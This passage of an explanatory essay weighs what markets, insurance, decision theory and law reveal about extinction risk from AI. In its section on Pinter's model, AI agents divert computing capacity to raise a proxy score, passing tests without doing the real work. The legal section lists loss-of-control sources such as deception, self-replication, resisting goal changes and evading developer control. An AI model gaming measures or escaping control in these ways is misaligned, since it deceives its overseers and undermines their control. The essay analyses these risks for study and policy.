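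The findings could also mean that the Ramsey rule leaves out too much. Andrews and Farboodi mention that AI might move wealth to people who save more, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. The economist Caleb Maresca has written one paper in which a race to own AI pushes interest rates up and another in which they fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, as Blockworks reported. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing.

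Chow and colleagues acknowledge that expected growth might not raise real interest rates if it came with great uncertainty, if people cared only about being richer than others, or if new products kept extra money as useful as before. They think it usually does raise them, and their data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys in 89 countries show that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi report that a 2026 version of the paper again finds this link for medium-term rates.

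Technology firms' investment suggests much higher expectations of AI than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, that forecasts for 2026 were about double that, and that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Neither investment nor bond yields show how likely the firms' managers or bond investors think extinction is.

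### AI shares as insurance against AI

People might buy shares in AI companies because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear an AI "singularity", a sudden leap in productivity that makes the economy richer but takes income away from ordinary households. AI agents generated most of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.

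In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. With a risk aversion coefficient of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends more than triple while other companies' dividends rise by 20%, so AI shares pay best when the household most needs the money.

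Households would like to insure themselves fully, but much of the gain goes to founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet, and households can't buy either. Listed AI shares are the best protection available, so households bid up their price. The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends when the chance of a singularity is 1% a year.

| Chance that a singularity ends in extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
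|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A higher chance of extinction makes AI shares less attractive, because they protect households against a singularity only if people survive to spend the dividends.

The ratio of prices can't reveal the probability of extinction, though. The ratio is 1.7 if the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% and a fifth of singularities end in extinction, but it is also 1.7 if the yearly chance is 0.8% and none do. Investors may also pay high prices for AI shares simply because they expect large profits.

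The model shows that expensive AI shares are compatible with fear of AI, but it doesn't show that fear explains today's prices. Chen admits in the preface that another result, about when households would want to block AI, is incorrect as written because it includes extinction risk. Chen adds that the AI agents checking the paper missed this error.

### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet on it. If they are right, he argues, other investors should start to worry before the catastrophe arrives, and those who bet early would make money. Their profits would also make their warnings more credible. The Economist assessed the challenge in September 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*.

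Investors can bet on some of the milder dangers. The price of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, has more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast yearly earnings, partly because investors fear AI-enabled hacking. An investor could also buy credit default swaps on regional banks that seem vulnerable to hackers. These contracts pay out if the bank defaults.

No contract can pay out after extinction, because the buyer and the seller would both be dead. Even someone who knew the probability would have no reason to buy protection, so the prices of such contracts can reveal only fear of partial losses. Bond yields could respond to fear of extinction, since such fear makes people less willing to save, but a rise in yields wouldn't show whether fear of extinction was the cause.

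Cowen could reply that pessimists can profit as soon as other people become more afraid, well before any extinction. Suppose a trader bets against a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end. If its yield rose from 3.05% to 4.05%, its price would fall by about 25%, and the trader could collect the profit before any catastrophe. But the bet would also make money if a war or a tariff raised yields, so winning it would be weak evidence about AI. The trader would lose money if investors never became afraid, even if the danger was real.

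Pessimists could also borrow money and spend it now. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% and borrows $100,000 for ten years at 2.5% after inflation will owe about $128,000. Allowing for the 10% chance that nobody is left to repay it, the expected repayment is about $115,000, equivalent to an interest rate of 1.4%, or about one percentage point less. Most people pay considerably more than the government does to borrow, so it would be rational for a pessimist not to borrow.

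Cowen's challenge works best against people who predict hacking, bank failures or other disasters that markets would survive. The lack of bets on extinction is weak evidence about whether people believe their own warnings.

### What insurers refuse to cover

People normally protect themselves against floods, fires and terrorism by buying insurance, and insurers have to put a price on the danger. Many insurers are reluctant to do this for AI. The Economist's article reports that Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, released a template in 2026 that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude such risks. A few start-ups offer AI insurance, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses. Even the physical risks to data centres are hard to insure.

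According to the article, AI losses are closer to Knightian uncertainty than to measurable risk. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $1 million claim could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. To be safe, it might charge $100,000, the expected cost at 10%. A customer who thinks the chance is 1% would consider $10,000 fair and refuse to buy, so the market can disappear even though neither side thinks a claim is likely.

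Losses that happen together are a second problem. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, it can expect to pay $100 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million. But if all the companies use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need far more capital to sell the same policies.

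Insurers might exclude AI damage because they expect large losses, because they can't estimate them, or because they couldn't survive paying all the claims at once, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean they expect disaster. The exclusions do support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody has a validated way to calculate these probabilities, and suggest that the same is true for accidents far smaller than extinction.

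Without insurance, a company that deploys AI bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful. It has much less reason to consider losses that fall on everyone else.

### Why shared losses leave firms too little reason for care

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that partly pursue their own goals. An agent's objective includes both its firm's profit and a "proxy score", which might reward passing a test without doing the work the test should measure. The agent can raise this score by diverting capacity from useful work. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

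Market prices discourage diversion to some extent. When AI agents do less useful work, firms need fewer workers alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make additional useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more reason to do it.

The common loss weakens this discipline because it reduces profits but not proxy scores. Agents who expect others to divert a lot expect their firms to keep less of their profits, so they divert more themselves. In one of Pinter's examples, which uses illustrative numbers, the economy can settle at diverting about 3% of capacity, where his formula gives about a 14% chance of the common loss, or about 87%, where it gives about a 99% chance. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but this is weak evidence for the same reason as Kauk's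 survey of language models.

Each firm is so small that it treats the chance of a common loss as fixed. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and the common loss would cost each of them $100 million. A firm can earn an extra $500,000 by installing more AI capacity, which raises the chance of the loss by 0.001 percentage points. The added risk costs that firm $1,000 on average, so it goes ahead, but it costs all the firms together $1 million. If every firm does the same, each gains $500,000 and loses $1 million on average.

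Better forecasts wouldn't solve this, because investors in Pinter's model already know the chance of the common loss and account for it when they value shares. No single investor can change that chance, so a market could price the danger correctly and still produce too much of it.

Pinter identifies three harms that firms ignore when they install AI capacity. First, when all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion. Second, the extra diversion makes the common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. Third, people are more likely to suffer the loss itself. In his numerical example, welfare would be highest if firms installed about 14% less capacity than they choose on their own.

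A general tax on AI capacity doesn't always help. In a version of the model with two sectors, software and consumer devices, more AI in the device sector can make software relatively scarce and raise its price. The software agents then do more useful work, and total diversion may fall. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector makes people better off overall, but a charge in the other makes them worse off.

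Firms can also pay to check what their agents do. If all firms check more, useful work increases, but wages also rise, which cancels part of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms can do better by jointly moving some spending from new capacity to checking, which can reduce diversion and the risk of a common loss without reducing useful production.

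## Choosing when the probability is tiny or disputed

No one can use market prices to infer the probability of extinction from AI, so people have to decide how to respond without an agreed figure. Some argue that even a tiny probability should guide our actions because so much is at stake. Others disagree about whether the probability is tiny, and need a way to decide what to do before they resolve that disagreement.

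### The argument from the size of the future

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites an estimate that, for each human born until now, as many as a billion billion more might live in the future. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so the total would be 10^29. Bostrom's minimum of 10^16 was far more cautious. Either number supports the following argument:

1. Humanity could have a very long future with a vast number of good lives.
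2. It is better for those lives to exist than not to exist.
3. Extinction would prevent them.
4. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.
5. So a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can be worth more than saving many people today.

In the *Summary* of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. She considers this conservative, because it assumes that AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that the money removes only 1% of that risk. If every dollar lowers the risk equally, $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. With 10^16 future lives at stake, that saves a million lives on average. The same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which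 provides mosquito nets.

Some people reject the second step because they hold what Parfit called a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it doesn't harm anyone who never comes to exist. The dispute over tiny probabilities is mostly about the fourth step.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the offer is real, his expected gain is 100 happy days, which is probably worth more to him than the wallet. If he is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*.

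Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize that makes a gamble with that probability of winning better than the certain good. She gives the example of a charity that will certainly save one person and another that has a 10^(−26) chance of saving 10^27 people. The second saves ten lives on average, so someone who maximises expected value should choose it and let the one person die.

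Most people find this absurd, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to avoid. Imagine that you are due to die tonight but have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange seems worth making. After ten of them, you have a 99% chance of living for ten billion years. After 50,000, you will almost certainly die tonight, because your ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

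To avoid ending up with the last ticket, you have to either refuse one of the exchanges, however much the devil adds to the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity.

Fanaticism also leads to strange behaviour. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of flips. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers playing the game to any prize it could give. Kosonen imagines a fanatic who owns a ticket for a slightly better game, which gives one extra life whatever happens. Once she sees her prize, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new ticket to the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the swap, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing every offer.

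Some philosophers defend fanaticism by arguing that people can't picture very large numbers and so shouldn't trust their intuitions about them. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that the case against fanaticism seems stronger the more we reflect on it.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton proposed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Someone who follows this rule would give the mugger nothing, however much he promises.

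This rule needs a threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet suggested one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton thinks the choice is subjective, within reason.

Wherever people set the threshold, whether a risk falls below it depends on how they describe the risk. An Effective Altruism Forum article, also called *Pascal's mugging*, points out that an existential risk of 1% a century is about one in 5.2 billion a minute. People would therefore act on the risk if they considered the whole century but ignore it if they considered each minute separately.

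Everyday safety raises the same problem. A comment on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the chance of being hit when crossing a road once without looking at very roughly eight in a million. That is below Buffon's threshold, which implies that nobody should bother to look, even though someone who crossed a road every day for 60 years without looking would have about a 16% chance of being hit.

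People can try to solve this by applying the threshold to a whole policy instead of a single occasion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of seat belts. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, so always wearing a seat belt isn't a bet on a tiny probability. But it is less clear which actions belong to the same policy when thousands of people each do something different to reduce the risk from AI.

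Beckstead and Thomas point out that any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. They therefore consider a better version, called tail discounting, which ignores the extreme ends of the distribution except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it leaves out the best outcomes up to a combined probability of one in 100,000, and the worst outcomes up to the same limit.

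Tail discounting still gives odd results near the threshold. It implies that a chance of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. It also allows fanaticism just above the threshold, where a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize would still beat any certain good.

### Putting a limit on value

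Fanaticism also fails if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose saving a few people counts in full, but no outcome can be worth more than saving a trillion. A 10^(−26) chance of saving any number of people is then worth at most a hundred-trillionth of a life, so the charity that saves one person for certain is far better.

With the same limit, the $10,000 spent on AI safety is worth about 100 lives, because its chance of making a difference is one in ten billion. That is far less than a million, but still 40 times what the malaria charity achieves. Some long shots can therefore remain the better option when the limit is high, and someone has to choose the limit.

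A limit also makes people oddly indifferent to very large gains. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first gamble is better.

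The value of helping people here could also depend on what happened far away. If great civilisations had flourished in distant galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit on value, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly count. Extra good matters much more in a universe that is far from the limit, so a bet on an unlikely theory could look attractive. For example, suppose people in a utopia have records of a splendid history that are almost certainly true. They might still do better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if the records are false over one that helps everyone only if they are true.

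For decisions about AI, a limit on value is probably easier to defend than a threshold, because dividing the same risk into smaller parts doesn't change the decision. But both can contradict firm beliefs about what matters.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad questions the first step of the argument, that humanity has a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect the future to be short. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives is worth v and that every century has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

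v(1 − r) / r

With a 20% risk, the future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the future after it. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation.

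Reducing the risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one, for instance because more people are alive or their lives are better. But its value increases much more for optimists than for pessimists. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk of extinction each century | Every century has equal value | The Nth century is worth N times as much | The Nth century is worth N² times as much |
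|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | 5 million |

In Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk every century and no growth in value, the $10,000 donation saves about seven lives on average instead of a million. This assumes that each century contains about 14 billion lives, based on a constant population of 11 billion and a lifespan of 80 years. Seven is still more than the malaria charity's 2.5, but the difference is small enough that doubts about what the money would achieve could determine which donation to choose.

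People can avoid this result by assuming that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, so halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead of one, halving this century's risk is worth only about 14 centuries. Thorstad calls the assumption of temporary danger the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks it has little support.

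AI may fit that hypothesis better than most dangers do, because much of its risk comes from the step of creating superintelligence. But surviving that step wouldn't remove the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, unless AI helped people to control them. Thorstad's objection is strong against anyone who assumes both a high permanent risk and a future of 10^16 lives, but it doesn't weaken the case for protecting the eight billion people alive today.

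### Whether the risk from AI is tiny

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above the proposed thresholds. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% is 1,000 times Buffon's threshold, and even the sceptics' median of 0.12% in the 2023 collaboration is 12 times that threshold. Shulman and Thornley combined Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and concluded that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade. That is roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident, a risk people already spend a great deal to reduce.

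But a decision depends on how much someone can change the risk, and that change may be tiny even if the risk is large. The $10,000 donation changes it by one in ten billion, far below both thresholds. Kosonen's $1 billion changes it by one in 100,000, below Buffon's threshold and just above Condorcet's. Shulman and Thornley claim that their programme of almost $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least one in 1,000, which is above both.

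Kosonen thinks donors should consider what they can achieve together. If many defences each had a very small probability of deflecting an asteroid, people who ignore probabilities below some threshold would launch none of them, even though launching them all would almost certainly work. A commenter on the *Summary* objects that someone who judges actions only by their effects on people's welfare should compare the options she has, which don't include other people's donations. This objection is hard to answer for an individual donor, but it doesn't apply to a government that funds the whole programme.

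Tail discounting may not exclude extinction either. Kosonen argues that there is a reasonable chance that human and animal suffering will make the future worse than extinction. In that case, extinction isn't at the extreme end of the distribution, so tail discounting doesn't ignore it.

The charge of fanaticism is therefore weak against governments and large funders who accept the published estimates. It is stronger against a small donor who justifies a gift by the number of future lives it might save, and against anyone who would spend without limit.

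### An estimate of one in a billion

Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone has little reason to act for the sake of people alive today. Removing the risk would save eight lives on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $80 million to the world, or about one cent per person.

Counting future generations could change this. With 10^16 future lives, removing a one-in-a-billion risk would save ten million lives on average, but this justifies acting only for someone willing to base the decision on so small a chance. That person is fully open to the charge of fanaticism and can reasonably refuse to act, as Monton's rule would recommend.

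Tiny estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to justify. Bostrom's 2013 example showed that a small chance of a serious mistake in the analysis can raise such an estimate to about one in 100,000. Removing a risk of that size would save an expected 80,000 of the people alive today, a benefit worth about $800 billion. Economists should therefore check whether a probability is really tiny before deciding how to treat it.

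### Four rules for a disputed probability

When people can't agree on a probability, they may not know which expected value to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and unbounded value among the main challenges to expected utility theory.

Suppose a government has to decide whether companies may build superintelligence now or must wait ten years while researchers work on safety. For illustration, the future is worth 100 if companies build now and the AI is safe, and 0 if it kills everyone. Waiting makes the AI safe but loses some of its benefits, so the future is worth 90.

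| | AI built now would be safe | AI built now would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Delay | 90 | 90 |

Under expected value, the government should let companies build if the risk is below 10%. Under maximin, it should choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 0 if they build and 90 if they wait, so it should make them wait regardless of the probability.

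A precautionary rule makes the people who want to take a risk prove that it is acceptable. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman argue for something similar in The Globalist's *Climate Change* (2015), where they want the burden of proof to fall on those who say that fat tails don't matter or that damage will be low. This example uses one of many possible versions of the rule, in which companies have to show that the risk is below 1%.

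The government could also consider every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, calculate each option's expected value at each one, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, building has an expected value between 85 and 99. Delay is worth 90 in every case, which is more than 85, so under this rule the government should delay.

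| What people know about the risk of building now | Expected value | Maximin | Precautionary rule | Set of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts proof that it is one in a billion | Build | Delay | Build | Build |
| Everyone agrees on 5% | Build | Delay | Delay | Build |
| It could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, and the average is 8% | Build | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Everyone agrees on 20% | Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay |

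Maximin looks worst in the top row, where the government gives up 10 points to avoid an expected loss of a ten-millionth of a point. In the second row, a precautionary rule is stricter than expected value even though nobody disputes the probability. In the third row, using a set of probabilities leads to delay only because people disagree. If they all settled on 8%, the government should let companies build.

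When a government uses a set of probabilities, its decision depends on which estimates it includes. If it includes every probability from 0 to 100%, the result is the same as under maximin, and if it includes only one, the result is the same as under expected value. The government can shrink the set by dropping the least reliable estimates, but it risks dropping the correct one. This approach shows whether the dispute between Hubinger and Huang affects the decision, though it doesn't settle the dispute. If every probability in the set were below 10%, the government could let companies build without deciding who was right.

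### When maximin makes sense

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. In *Maximin* (2020), he gives four conditions under which it can be attractive:

1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst case is improbable, but so bad that preventing it may still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.
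3. The probability distribution has a fat tail.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two cases, cost-benefit analysis can already justify preventing the worst outcome, so maximin adds little. Maximin matters most in the fourth case, Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein warns that it is harder to defend in the third and fourth cases if prevention is very expensive or means giving up large benefits. A new technology might bring what he calls a miracle, and if nobody can put a probability on disaster, the same may be true of the miracle.

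This warning matters for AI, which might cure diseases and make people much richer. In the decision table, delay lowers the value of the future by only 10 points. If the loss were 60 points, the government should still delay under maximin, because 40 is better than 0. It would give up more than half the value of the future without considering how likely the disaster was.

Few people are completely ignorant about the risk from AI. Someone who would be surprised to learn that it was either one in a billion or 99% can rule out some probabilities. A set of probabilities represents that knowledge better than maximin does.

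### When delay is dangerous too

Sunstein's best-known objection to precautionary rules is that there are often risks on every side. A rule that forbids all serious risks can therefore forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Suppose everyone might die during the ten-year delay, because a less careful country builds superintelligence first or because terrorists release a virus that AI could have stopped. The worst case is now 0 for both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. If nobody can show that the risk of waiting is below 1%, the precautionary rule forbids both delaying and building, but the government has to do one of them.

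The other rules still give an answer. If the risk of waiting could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, the lowest expected value of delay is 81 and the lowest for building is 85, so the government should let companies build. If the risk of waiting is at most 4%, the lowest expected value of delay rises to 86.4, so the government should delay.

Supporters of precaution can reply that people usually have time to learn while they wait, whereas extinction is final. That is a good reason to prefer delay if the risks of waiting and going ahead are about equal, but anyone making the choice still has to estimate the risk of waiting.

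### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have written rules for catastrophic AI risk without agreeing on its probability. In July 2025, the European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must always assess their most capable models for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Possible sources of loss of control include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

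Under the code, companies estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. They have to define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. This resembles a precautionary rule, since the company has to justify going ahead. But the company also sets the standard, and signing the code is voluntary.

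California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of victims. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

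- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law sets no probability above which a risk counts as "material". It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. It doesn't require them to delay a model if the risk is above a certain level, so developers still make the choice in the decision table themselves.

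SB 53's threshold of 50 victims is very low compared with extinction, which makes the law easier to justify. The median expert in the LEAP survey thought an AI disaster on roughly this scale was more likely than not by 2050. A legislator can therefore support SB 53 without accepting any estimate of p(doom) or giving any weight to future generations.

The two definitions treat a peaceful loss of control differently. If a single AI system ran the world without hurting anyone or damaging property, and nobody could shut it down, it would meet the EU's definition but not California's. Gradual disempowerment could meet neither definition, because each company might still be able to direct, modify and shut down its own model even if society as a whole could no longer manage without these models.
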